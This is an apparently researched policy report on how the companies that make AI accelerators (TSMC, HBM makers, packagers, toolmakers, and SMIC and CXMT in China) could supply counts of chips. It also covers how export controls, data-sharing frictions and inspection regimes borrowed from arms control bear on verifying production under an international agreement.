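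IDC reports that TSMC has raised its capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, to 125,000 wafers a month and that orders are spilling over to other companies. This makes accelerators slightly harder to count, because some that TSMC would have packaged itself now go through a second company. Amkor and SPIL, which belongs to the Taiwanese group ASE, already package chips in NVIDIA's American supply chain.

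Seven companies could account for nearly all the leading accelerators made outside China: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix, Micron, Amkor and ASE. Samsung operates in all three parts of the supply chain.

### The companies that make the machines

The factories depend on another small group of companies, their suppliers. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ASML is the only manufacturer of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip.

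KLA, a Californian company, dominates process control, the market for metrology and inspection equipment, which also has many smaller companies. KLA's share is about 60% according to Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund run by students at the University of Iowa, and 58% in 2025 according to Trefis, a site for investors. Trefis says this is about seven times the share of the closest competitor. That would give the competitor about 8%, so at least five companies must share the remaining 42%.

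In the annual filing published with KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025), KLA names Applied Materials, ASML, Hitachi High-Tech, Onto Innovation and Lasertec among its competitors. Their strengths differ:

- Hitachi High-Tech is best known for the electron microscopes that measure line widths.
- Lasertec specializes in inspecting photomasks, including those for EUV.
- Applied Materials mostly sells machines that deposit and etch films, but it also makes electron-beam inspection tools.
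- ASML sells tools that measure overlay and send corrections to its lithography machines, as well as electron-beam tools that look for defects.

One company could supply a list of every EUV machine ever sold, but a similar list of metrology tools would need at least half a dozen companies.

### Indispensable companies and informed ones

A company can be essential to making accelerators without knowing how many are made. ASML could stop a competitor to TSMC from building a leading-edge fab by refusing to sell it EUV machines, but those machines print phone processors as well as AI chips. A packaging company's customers could replace it, with some delay, but it knows exactly how many working accelerators it shipped.

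| Company | Effect if it stopped supplying | What it can know about a count |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Production of most leading accelerators stops | Wafers, good dies and finished packages, by customer |
| HBM makers | Production stops when stocks run out | Memory stacks sold to each buyer |
| Amkor, ASE | Customers look for another packager | Finished packages for their own customers |
| ASML | Existing fabs keep running for a while, but new ones stall | Where it sold its machines, and something about their use |
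| KLA and its competitors | Existing fabs keep running for a while, but new processes take longer to perfect | Where they sold their tools, and the condition of those they service |

Export controls have mostly relied on the power to refuse supply, which is why equipment makers feature so heavily in them. Verifying a count of accelerators depends more on what companies know than on how hard they are to replace, and the companies at the top of the table know the most.

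When production is concentrated in a few companies, outsiders can also estimate a company's output without its help. In October 2026 the brokerage Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, explains that Bernstein could separate the two because their plants are in different provinces. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, while SK Hynix's production is in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi.

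This method would be much less useful if several memory makers shared a province. It also gives a figure in dollars, so an analyst needs a price to convert it into a number of stacks. In September, Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's. Bernstein read this as a sign of newer products, but it did not mean that Samsung's prices were four times as high. But because the figures come from export records, an analyst can use them to check what the manufacturers report.

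### What equipment makers learn about their tools

An equipment maker knows what it has sold to each customer, and often learns of a new production line before it is built. KLA had $7.9 billion of unfilled orders in June 2025. It expected to recognize 71% to 76% of that as revenue within a year, and most of the rest in the year after. Customers can postpone or cancel, so the order book is an early sign of new capacity but doesn't measure it.

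The machines need maintenance after they are sold. KLA earned $2.7 billion from services in its 2025 fiscal year, or 22% of its revenue, and more than three-quarters of that service revenue came from recurring contracts. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor presentation summary* (2026) describes KLA using a data and analytics platform to move from reactive service to predictive service, which finds problems before a machine fails. That would be hard to do without data from machines in use. ASML's engineers also use machine diagnostics in the field to make preventive maintenance more efficient.

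ASML also seems to know roughly how much its customers use their machines. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth in ASML's service sales mainly to having more machines in the field and to customers using them more. Usage figures for one fab would give a rough indication of how many layers it had printed. ASML couldn't work out the number of wafers from them unless it also knew how often each wafer returned to the machine, and the figures wouldn't show what the chips were for.

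There is no public evidence that KLA or ASML receives its customers' wafer identifiers, yields or order books. Both companies sell software that handles such data. KLA's programs collect and analyze results from inspection, metrology and process machines, and ASML's computing platform combines lithography and metrology data. But a factory can run a supplier's software without sending the supplier its results, and a foundry has strong reasons to keep its customers' yields confidential.

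A toolmaker that received all the data its tools recorded would still see only part of a fab's production, because fabs measure only a sample of wafers and buy tools from several suppliers.

Sales records also become less reliable with age. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many of its customers sell machines they no longer need. ASML refurbishes and services some of these and sold 27 used systems itself in 2025. If a second owner never contacts ASML, it may not know where the machine is. This problem probably matters less for EUV machines, which are few, recent and hard to run without ASML's support.

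Toolmakers are therefore more useful for finding out where advanced chips could be made than for counting the chips. Their information could help confirm that a country has declared all its fabs, as long as the country bought its equipment from companies willing to share it.

### Production in China

SMIC is the main exception to the small group. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls it China's only 7 nm-class foundry and reports that it ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $3.19 billion, of which 90.8% came from China and 7.8% from the United States. SMIC gets so little of its revenue from American customers that American officials can't put much pressure on it by threatening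 those sales.

Most of that revenue probably has little to do with accelerators. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the quarter's growth to chips that support AI systems, such as power, specialty memory and controller chips. An outsider estimating Huawei's output would need figures for SMIC's advanced lines alone, and the published ones are rough. *华为43%，寒武11%*, published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 in July 2026, reported that Huawei would take 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year and Cambricon 11%. If that capacity is still near the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues projected for the end of 2025, Huawei's share is about 19,000 wafers a month, which presumably also covers its phone processors.

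Demand is well above what SMIC can make. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this shortage limits China's effort to replace NVIDIA more immediately than any weakness in chip design.

SMIC has also had to work without EUV machines, which ASML has never had permission to sell to China. It instead uses repeated exposures on older machines, which ASML notes takes more masks and process steps. SMIC's technology is still improving. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor, made on SMIC's latest 7 nm-class process. The process fits transistors more densely than earlier ones, but the chip is still much less efficient than foreign competitors' chips.

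Huawei may also have its own factories. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei had acquired at least two chip plants and was building three more, under other companies' names. It is not publicly known how many accelerators these plants make, if any. A plant that makes chips only for its owner isn't a foundry, so it would not appear in a foundry ranking such as TrendForce's or in SMIC's records.

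CXMT is China's leading memory company. Counterpoint puts its share of DRAM revenue at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10% in the second. Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under more pressure as the others ship their latest and most expensive HBM. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue is a poor guide to its output of HBM, the memory that matters for accelerators.

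In another *Global Times* article, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma (2026) reports that CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September. Huawei also brought forward the 960DT, the next model in its Ascend line, by nine months to early 2027 and promised yearly upgrades through 2029. How much hardware follows these announcements still depends on SMIC's capacity and the supply of memory.

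China also has its own makers of metrology and inspection tools, such as Skyverse and Jingce. KLA named no Chinese competitors in 2025, although it warned of possible new entrants. China accounted for 33% of KLA's revenue that fiscal year, according to Henry Fund, compared with 26% for Taiwan and 12% for South Korea. Chinese fabs would be unlikely to buy so much from an American company if domestic tools could do the same work. Many of those purchases were probably for older processes, though, so they don't show what equipment SMIC uses on its advanced lines.

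### Controls on measuring equipment

In October 2022, the United States began restricting chipmaking equipment for advanced Chinese fabs and limited the help Americans could give those fabs. It restricted more equipment in October 2023. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more machines, including some made abroad with American technology or with chips that depend on it. The bureau's announcement listed metrology and inspection tools among the equipment covered.

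Allies have followed. In January 2025 the Netherlands expanded its licensing rules to cover more equipment, mainly certain metrology and inspection systems, according to ASML. In November 2025 the European Union added some of the Dutch controls to its own list, so all member states now require licenses for the equipment those controls cover.

US export controls are meant to keep China's advanced fabs from growing, but they also make those fabs harder to observe, at least through Western suppliers. KLA can't sell to or service certain Chinese companies without a license, and SMIC has been on the US Entity List since 2020. When engineers stop visiting a fab, their knowledge of its machines goes out of date.

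### Whether the controls slow China or speed up substitution

SMIC is still making 7 nm-class chips while three foreign companies have moved to 2 nm. Its latest process is inefficient by international standards, and its customers can't get enough wafers. We would expect all of this if export controls were working, but the shortage is weak evidence by itself because TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked too.

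BIS acknowledged the other effect in its December 2024 rule, citing substantial public information that China was responding to the controls by supporting research, building alternative fabs and funding domestic equipment makers. James says the sanctions give SMIC a captive market, because Chinese designers who can't use TSMC have nowhere else to go for 7 nm-class chips. Industry observers quoted in the *Global Times* call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether the US tightens or relaxes its controls. The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in promoting that view, but SMIC's profits make it believable.

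The share of the substitution caused by the controls is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. BIS notes that Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so some of this investment would have happened anyway.

Sales figures don't settle the question either. KLA's management expects China's share of its revenue to fall to the mid-20s in percentage terms, and Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* puts China at roughly 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026. Export controls, domestic substitutes and faster growth elsewhere could each cause such a decline. KLA's total revenue rose to $13.58 billion in the year to June 2026, according to I-Connect007 (2026), and a quarter of that would still be $3.4 billion. ASML found that Chinese demand for equipment in 2025 was stronger than it had expected.

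The controls have most likely held back China's best processes more than its overall production, while giving domestic suppliers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Slower progress at SMIC means fewer accelerators to count, but Western companies know a little less about a factory each time a Chinese tool replaces a foreign one.

### How many companies each use would need

For US export controls, the seven companies outside China could be enough to establish how many leading accelerators reach the market. All of them depend on American technology or customers, and BIS already regulates most of them. The group is also likely to stay small for several years. ASML has no competitor in EUV, and Counterpoint expects the main new memory fabs to start production only around 2028. Intel and Samsung are already in the group, so it would not grow if they took accelerator orders away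 from TSMC.

An agreement that includes China would also need SMIC, CXMT, the companies that package Huawei's chips, and any fabs Huawei controls. That might only double the number of companies. The larger problem is that neither the seven companies nor any Western equipment maker could supply or check the Chinese companies' production records.

Leaving out Chinese factories would barely change a world total at present, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of NVIDIA's. But the total would omit nearly everything China makes for itself, which is the output the other parties to an agreement would most want to check.

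## What do companies and host governments gain or lose by sharing factory data?

The seven companies that could account for nearly all leading accelerators made outside China already have the records needed for a count. Whether they would share them depends on what the records would reveal to competitors, customers and governments, and on what the companies would get in return.

### What each number gives away

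Korea Daily's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* calls yield a key indicator of a chipmaker's manufacturing ability and says it is often confidential. A rival could use it to work out the cost of each working die. At $20,000 for a wafer, within the range Epoch AI assumes for 3 nm, a die the size of the H100's costs about $710 if 28 dies on the wafer work and $480 if 42 do. If a foundry that gets 28 learned that a rival gets 42 at the same wafer price, it would know it had to cut its price by a third to compete.

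A customer that buys whole wafers can usually see the yield of its own dies from the test results, but it doesn't see other customers' yields. If it learned that a competitor's dies of similar size had a higher yield, it could demand a discount or more help from the foundry's engineers.

Capacity figures matter most in price negotiations. A buyer who knows that a fifth of a production line is idle can hold out for a lower price, while one who knows that the line is full will probably pay what the foundry asks. Yield and capacity data are also useful to foreign governments. For example, if American officials knew both for SMIC's 7 nm lines, they could tell fairly precisely whether export controls were working.

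Customer lists are the most awkward records for a foundry to share because they contain its customers' secrets. Wafers take about three months to make, so AMD could use a foundry's order book to estimate how many accelerators NVIDIA planned to sell next quarter. A government could search the same records for companies to sanction.

Some of these secrets are valuable enough to steal. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for taking TSMC's proprietary data, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors had also raided the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking trade secrets to Intel. The Tokyo Electron case is a bad precedent for having equipment makers pass on factory data, since the engineer worked for one.

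Contracts are another limit because, as BIS noted, they may forbid a foundry to analyze a customer's design file. Designers have good reason to want this restriction, since the foundry also works for their competitors. As a result, a foundry may have the file that would show whether a chip is an accelerator but not be allowed to examine it.

### The data request of 2021

In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies across the industry to fill in a voluntary questionnaire by November 8. In its *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked chipmakers to list the products with the largest order backlogs and, for each product, the past month's sales, the places of fabrication and packaging, and the top three customers with their shares of sales. It also asked about lead times, spare capacity,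 expansion plans, and stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming products, but not about yield.

Full answers in 2021 would have been a good start on a count of accelerators, because multiplying a product's sales by a customer's share gives that customer's purchases. Companies were least willing to provide these sales and customer figures.

Taiwanese legislators asked whether Washington could force TSMC to hand over its customer list, inventory and production plans. Kung Ming-hsin, a minister who sat on TSMC's board and oversaw the state fund that holds a large stake in the company, replied that confidentiality agreements prevented TSMC from disclosing sensitive details (Hsu and Wang, *TSMC would not reveal confidential customer information to the US*).

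TSMC met the deadline and said its response contained no customer-specific information. Business Recorder's *TSMC says it did not release any detailed customer data* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix also planned to leave out details, according to two sources. AppleInsider lists Micron, Western Digital and the Taiwanese foundry UMC among the companies that sent edited responses. Micron and Western Digital are American, so foreign companies' distrust of Washington does not fully explain the reluctance.

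ITPro's *TSMC vows not to share sensitive customer data following US request* reports that the Biden administration had hinted it might use a Cold War-era law if the voluntary answers were poor. In January 2022, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that "in a few instances" the department had not got what it needed and would go company by company (Shepardson 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

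The US Department of Commerce still received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. It learned that the vast majority of fabs were running at more than 90% of capacity and that median demand among buyers was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. These aggregate figures were enough to study a shortage, but counting accelerators requires knowing which company bought what.

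### Subsidies in exchange for data

In 2023 the Commerce Department asked for more data, this time from companies applying for CHIPS Act funding. The act set aside $52 billion for chip research and manufacturing in the United States. According to KED Global's *Korean chipmakers*, applicants had to submit wafer numbers, operating rates, production volumes, yields and expected prices, along with their use of materials such as silicon and nitrogen.

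Three people in the Korean chip industry said that supplying projected yields, utilization and prices was like revealing corporate strategy, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance. Lincoln Daily News' *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria* reports that then-President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea raised the "excessive level of information provision" with the US trade representative. TSMC shared the Korean companies' concerns about the subsidy conditions. In its formal comments, South Korea asked Washington to limit the exposure of trade secrets and to sign nondisclosure agreements with the companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Submits Opinions on Semiconductor Act to US*.

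TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all accepted awards, which the department made final in late 2024. It isn't public how much of the requested data each company supplied, or whether the department relaxed its demands. But companies that had edited their answers to a questionnaire two years earlier, when they were offered no money, stayed in the award process when the department asked for yields and billions of dollars were at stake.

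### What the industry disliked about the foundry rule

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 offered only continued permission to trade, not money. Two months later the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members make up more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, sent BIS seven comments on the foundry provisions. Most of them concern chips that the association thinks the rule shouldn't cover.

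It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be used for AI training. The exemption would have been fairly narrow, because even a 137 mm² phone processor made at 7 nm has about 12 billion transistors by the rule's formula.

The association also asked for exemptions for test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, and for "multi-project wafers," on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These wafers usually yield a few hundred dies of each design per batch. If BIS insisted on some control, the association suggested a threshold of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per batch for each end user. That is tiny compared with a year's output of accelerators, but the limit would apply to each batch, so a regulator would need a running total to know how many prototypes a customer had received.

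Another objection is that the packaging firm must attest too early. When a designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs a signed transistor count from the packager before it can ship the wafers there. The packager can't give an accurate count for a finished chip it hasn't received, and it depends on the foundry for technical details, so in practice it would be attesting to a planned count. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement when the foundry ships to an approved packager.

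The comment on "dummy" transistors raises the most awkward confidentiality problem. Designers add these non-working transistors to a layout so that etching and polishing act evenly across the chip, and the association wanted BIS not to count them toward the 30 billion limit. The rule's formula can't separate dummies from working transistors, so somebody would have to examine the layout to exclude them, which a foundry's contract may not allow.

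The other two comments ask BIS to treat subsidiaries of approved companies as approved, and to accept applications only from firms that design or package chips, because a company that only tests chips cannot verify a transistor count.

None of the seven comments objects to the foundries' quarterly sales reports to BIS. That may be because many of the association's members are designers that BIS had already approved, so the reports would cover other companies' orders. We can't infer that NVIDIA or AMD would accept the same reporting on their own orders.

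### Reasons to keep and share better records

Companies already have commercial reasons to trace parts for recalls and to catch counterfeits, but neither use requires them to disclose much. The connector maker Omnetics, for example, could spot a suspicious surplus of its products without publishing how many it had made.

Market access is a stronger incentive to share. A foundry or packager that loses BIS's trust could lose most of its business in advanced chips, and NVIDIA has to supply test results and sales figures before it can ship H200s to China. Good records also help a foundry under investigation, as TSMC was over the Sophgo orders, show which questions it asked its customer and when.

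Export law does less to reward companies that come forward, since disclosing a violation can reduce a penalty but doesn't rule one out. A proposed procurement rule would do more. It would implement Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for 2023, which will bar US agencies from buying electronics that contain certain semiconductors, including those made by SMIC and CXMT, starting December 23, 2027. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, published the proposed rule in February 2026.

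A contract bidder would first have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips in its products came from. It could search suppliers' and manufacturers' websites or use commercial tools for tracing supply chains. If that didn't settle the matter, it would have to ask its suppliers, who would inquire and certify in turn. The bidder would then certify the result. After winning the contract, it would have 72 hours to report any prohibited chip it found or had reason to suspect, though the statute allows up to 60 days.

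In return, the draft would protect a contractor from civil liability if it gives timely notice of a prohibited chip in someone else's product. If the contractor made or assembled the product itself, it would also have to show a "comprehensive and documentable effort" to find and remove such chips. That gives assemblers a reason to record the origin of even cheap parts that they would otherwise never trace. The rule would also apply to very small purchases, although commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until December 2028.

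Eighteen respondents sent early comments to the council in 2024. Some urged it to limit the cost of compliance and protect proprietary information, and some pointed out that a prohibited part can enter a product at almost any phase of manufacturing. The draft rule protects trade secrets fairly well, because a supplier can certify that it uses no SMIC chips without naming the foundry it does use. Because it requires so little disclosure, the rule would also do little to help verify accelerator counts. A server maker could comply fully without telling anyone how many servers it had built.

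### Taiwan

Taiwan hosts most of the world's AI chip manufacturing, and its government has its own interests in what TSMC reveals and to whom. As of June 2026, Taiwanese law did not make unauthorized exports of AI chips to China a crime. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors needed some other offense to bring a case. In May, prosecutors made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers, on a charge of falsifying documents.

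That is changing, mostly because of a trade deal. In February 2026, AIT and TECRO, the offices that the United States and Taiwan use in place of embassies, concluded an agreement that commits Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones, particularly the rule that extends US controls to foreign-made chips. Taiwan will also set up criminal and administrative enforcement against smuggling and cooperate on restricting business with companies on the US Entity List.

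Taiwan gets a lot in exchange. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists a general tariff of 15%, or the standard rate if higher, and preferential treatment in any chip tariffs in view of Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment." The agreement also lets Washington take Taiwan's cooperation into account when administering U.S. export controls. None of its ten paragraphs on export controls calls for Taiwan to report how many chips its factories make.

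By October, Taiwan was preparing to add AI servers and the latest chips to its control list, with up to five years in prison for smugglers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Explaining the policy, Kung Ming-hsin, by then economy minister, said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones." Kung's two positions are reasonably consistent, because Taiwan can agree to stop certain exports without disclosing TSMC's orders. On December 7, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Taiwan and the United States were investigating servers smuggled to China through third countries, and that Taiwan was still weighing wider controls.

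The word "some" in Kung's statement reflects reluctance in Taiwan. Taipei Times reports that its leaders are uncomfortable restricting an industry that has made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest. In 2025 they curbed chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there, then lifted the curbs after two days. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports milder doubt from a Taiwanese researcher, who advised the government to review older US listings for gaps in its own controls but not to adopt every US designation automatically.

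A host government can also control what it discloses about an investigation. Taiwanese authorities suspected that the people detained in May had already sent at least one batch of servers to Japan, bound for Hong Kong. Their press release mentioned neither the suspicion nor Japan. An American official who relied on Taiwan to report diversions would have to allow for such omissions, even from a friendly government.

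### China

Beijing has objected at nearly every stage. When TSMC answered the 2021 questionnaire, state media and social networks in China speculated about the danger, although an analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* saw little threat in what looked like standard practice. After Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused its ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) quotes a mainland expert who warned that such controls would turn Taiwan from a high-tech island into a "hollowed-out" one. It also cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that industry insiders expected higher compliance costs. The Global Times is state-run and chooses Taiwanese sources that support its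 position, but the insiders are probably right about costs.

These objections are mostly about Taiwan siding with Washington. China's complaints about tracking the chips themselves have been about security. For example, Chinese authorities questioned whether NVIDIA's products contained backdoors. A Chinese buyer might reasonably worry about security whatever the purpose of the tracking, since a chip that reports its location to an American server gives information to a rival government.

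China is also a host government and has SMIC's data to protect. Figures for SMIC's yields and advanced capacity would help Washington decide which equipment to restrict next, so Beijing has more to lose from disclosing them than Taipei does from disclosing TSMC's.

### Ways to limit what gets out

Governments and companies have already tried several ways of sharing less than the full record.

| Method | Use so far | Limitation for an accelerator count |
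|---|---|---|
| Publish only medians and totals | Results of the 2021 data request | Hides which companies' figures disagree |
| Submit a confidential version and a public one | 2021 data request | Companies still left out what they considered most sensitive |
| Legal duty of confidentiality | CHIPS Act applications | Binds only the government that accepts it |
| Attest that a chip meets a condition | Foundry rule; the draft procurement rule would add another | Usually gives no quantity |
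| Let an independent party check | Laboratory tests of chips bound for China | Has not extended to factory records |
| Register a hash and keep the record | Proposed design; no known use for wafer maps | Somebody eventually has to see the record |

Aggregate reporting worked in 2021 because more than 150 companies responded, but it works badly for an industry with three memory makers and one dominant foundry. If the government published the total number of memory stacks, Samsung could subtract its own output and learn what SK Hynix and Micron had made together. A total for leading accelerator dies would be almost the same as TSMC's own figure. Totals also prevent the most useful check, comparing one foundry's shipments with one packager's receipts.

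An independent checker could make that comparison without sharing the underlying records. The closest example now in force is the laboratory testing of H200s, but the laboratory examines only the chips and does not see the factory's records. As a more limited version under the draft procurement rule, the Commerce Department is considering a website that would list organizations that have certified their products as free of prohibited chips. A buyer could rely on the list without learning who supplies its suppliers.

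How much a company would lose also depends on which count it is asked for. The number of working dies that a foundry ships and a packager receives reveals a customer's volume but not the yield. NVIDIA's volume would not be much of a secret, since Jensen Huang has announced shipment totals on stage. A full material balance also requires counting rejected dies, which would reveal the exact yield. A foundry would probably agree to share counts of working dies long before counts of rejects.

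The CHIPS Act has the strongest confidentiality protection of the American examples. According to NIST, that protection covers everything an applicant submits, from the first statement of interest to later reports, and the Freedom of Information Act separately exempts trade secrets. The CHIPS Act also requires the Commerce Secretary to coordinate with the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments, so data withheld from the public may still be shared outside the office that collected it.

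Exchanges between governments also have a precedent. The US-Taiwan trade agreement reaffirms arrangements, in force since December 2024, for customs cooperation, the exchange of confidential information and compliance visits. These arrangements were written for customs matters such as duty evasion, not chip production, but they already give officials on both sides a legal way to share commercial secrets. Taiwan's authorities would have a say in what was shared.

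## Could factory monitoring support an agreement between rival states?

Taiwan and the United States can exchange confidential customs records because neither suspects the other of hiding an AI program. An agreement between the United States and China would have to work without that trust. Since 2023 researchers have described how inspectors could monitor chip factories under such an agreement. Most think this is technically feasible, though several assume that both governments have already agreed to let inspectors in.

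### What the proposals ask of a chip factory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on training large AI models. Each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and inspectors would examine the snapshots on a random sample of chips. Inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so a group of governments would keep a directory of accelerators and their owners, starting at the factory. The group would monitor production lines at advanced fabs, perhaps with continuous video of key machines. After that, whoever held a wafer or die would be responsible for it until the finished chip's number was entered in the directory.

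Shavit thought it might be "relatively straightforward" to work out how many advanced chips the world makes, because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many chips inspectors would have to examine in each round:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

*How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. If all of them were on a list and 10,000 were being used for a forbidden training run, inspectors would need to examine about 4,700 chips chosen at random from the list to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. That is a manageable number, but if a factory had kept 10,000 chips off the list, sampling the listed chips would not reveal them.

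In an appendix, Baker goes through the ways a state could obtain unlisted chips and matches each with countermeasures.

| Violation | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|
| A declared fab makes more chips than it reports | Put instruments on its machines or power systems, monitor its purchases of materials, and check shipments at its gates |
| A declared fab has undeclared machines | Search for them, compare the building with its declared layout, and monitor purchases of equipment |
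| A fab is secret | Use satellites, monitor suppliers' sales, and demand access to suspicious sites |
| Chips disappear on the way to a data center | Film the journey and make spot checks at declared sites |

Most of these measures depend on the inspectors' own instruments or on other companies' records. Inspectors would treat the fab's tracking data mainly as a declaration to test, which is sensible when the state could order the fab to falsify the data. Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, but describes it to show that nuclear methods could be adapted and does not recommend adopting it.

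Wasil and colleagues suggest a cruder check, in which inspectors would use a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its output. Inspectors could also pull chips off the line partway through production to look for any security features the agreement requires. The upper limit would be easy to establish, but it would not closely constrain the number of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US accelerator designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, so a limit based on machines could be roughly ten times too high.

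The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers more of the supply chain. Under its Article VI, monitoring begins with the fabrication of logic and high-bandwidth memory and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the accelerators are in a declared data center. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible. Scher and colleagues call monitoring of existing production "quite feasible," partly because most AI chips in 2025 came from versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to an annex that the parties would still have to negotiate.

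*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which six include some tracking of chip production and only three include fab inspections. It concludes that tracking would be technically sufficient for new chips, since governments could, in the worst case, halt production at the few plants involved. The paper explicitly leaves out two subjects that contain most of the difficulty for an agreement between rivals: legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

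### How inspectors work in other fields

Most of these ideas come from nuclear arms control, where verification usually starts with a declaration. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must report how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Baker points out that even false declarations help, because a government then has to tell a detailed lie that can conflict with other evidence. Syria, for example, bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and told the IAEA it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency later concluded that Syria had very likely been trying to build a secret reactor. A fab's declared output could similarly conflict with its purchases of blank wafers.

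At declared nuclear sites, the IAEA seals containers and installs cameras to avoid measuring the same material twice. If neither the seals nor the cameras show that anyone has touched the material, the earlier measurement stands. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. To guard against tampering, it seals the cameras, authenticates their data and tests equipment against calibration materials. Seals would suit accelerators in a warehouse much better than wafers in a fab, because wafers move between machines hundreds of times.

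The Soviet Union and the United States continuously monitored missile assembly plants in each other's territory, three in all, without going inside. According to Baker, this meant sending 30 monitors to live and work nearby. They watched the perimeter and inspected anything leaving through the gates that was big enough to hold a banned missile, using X-rays if necessary. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, allowed these inspections for 13 years.

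The appeal of this arrangement for a chip factory is that gate monitors never see the production line. But missiles are large, whereas one standard carrier of 25 wafers holds between 700 and 1,050 good dies at the yields in the earlier H100 example. Monitors at a fab would therefore have to open and count small packages as well as weigh trucks.

Chemical weapons inspectors regularly inspect commercial plants. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tour a facility, draw up an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records. The organisation sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and inspects facilities that handle the riskier ones more intensively. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows "challenge inspections," which a government can demand at short notice if it suspects a violation.

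Officials already work permanently in some private plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. These examples show that a business can function with inspectors on site, but the inspectors work for the plant's own government, so the missile plants are a better guide to what rivals will tolerate.

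Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type of nuclear treaty, although weaker earlier systems did fail. This record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts to cheat. Nuclear material is also unusually easy to track because it is rare and gives off radiation. Even so, detection can be slow. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia started work on the banned missile. Baker judges this was probably early enough to deny Russia a big strategic advantage. Five years would be much too slow for accelerators, which Scher and colleagues say typically last only a few years.

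### Telling an AI chip from other chips

Inspectors can recognize a missile by sight, but Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does or how well it does it. They argue that AI chips now stand out because of their large high-bandwidth memory and the circuits devoted to multiplying matrices, though they expect designs to change.

That memory is no help at the fab, before packaging, and one new Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, probably does without it.

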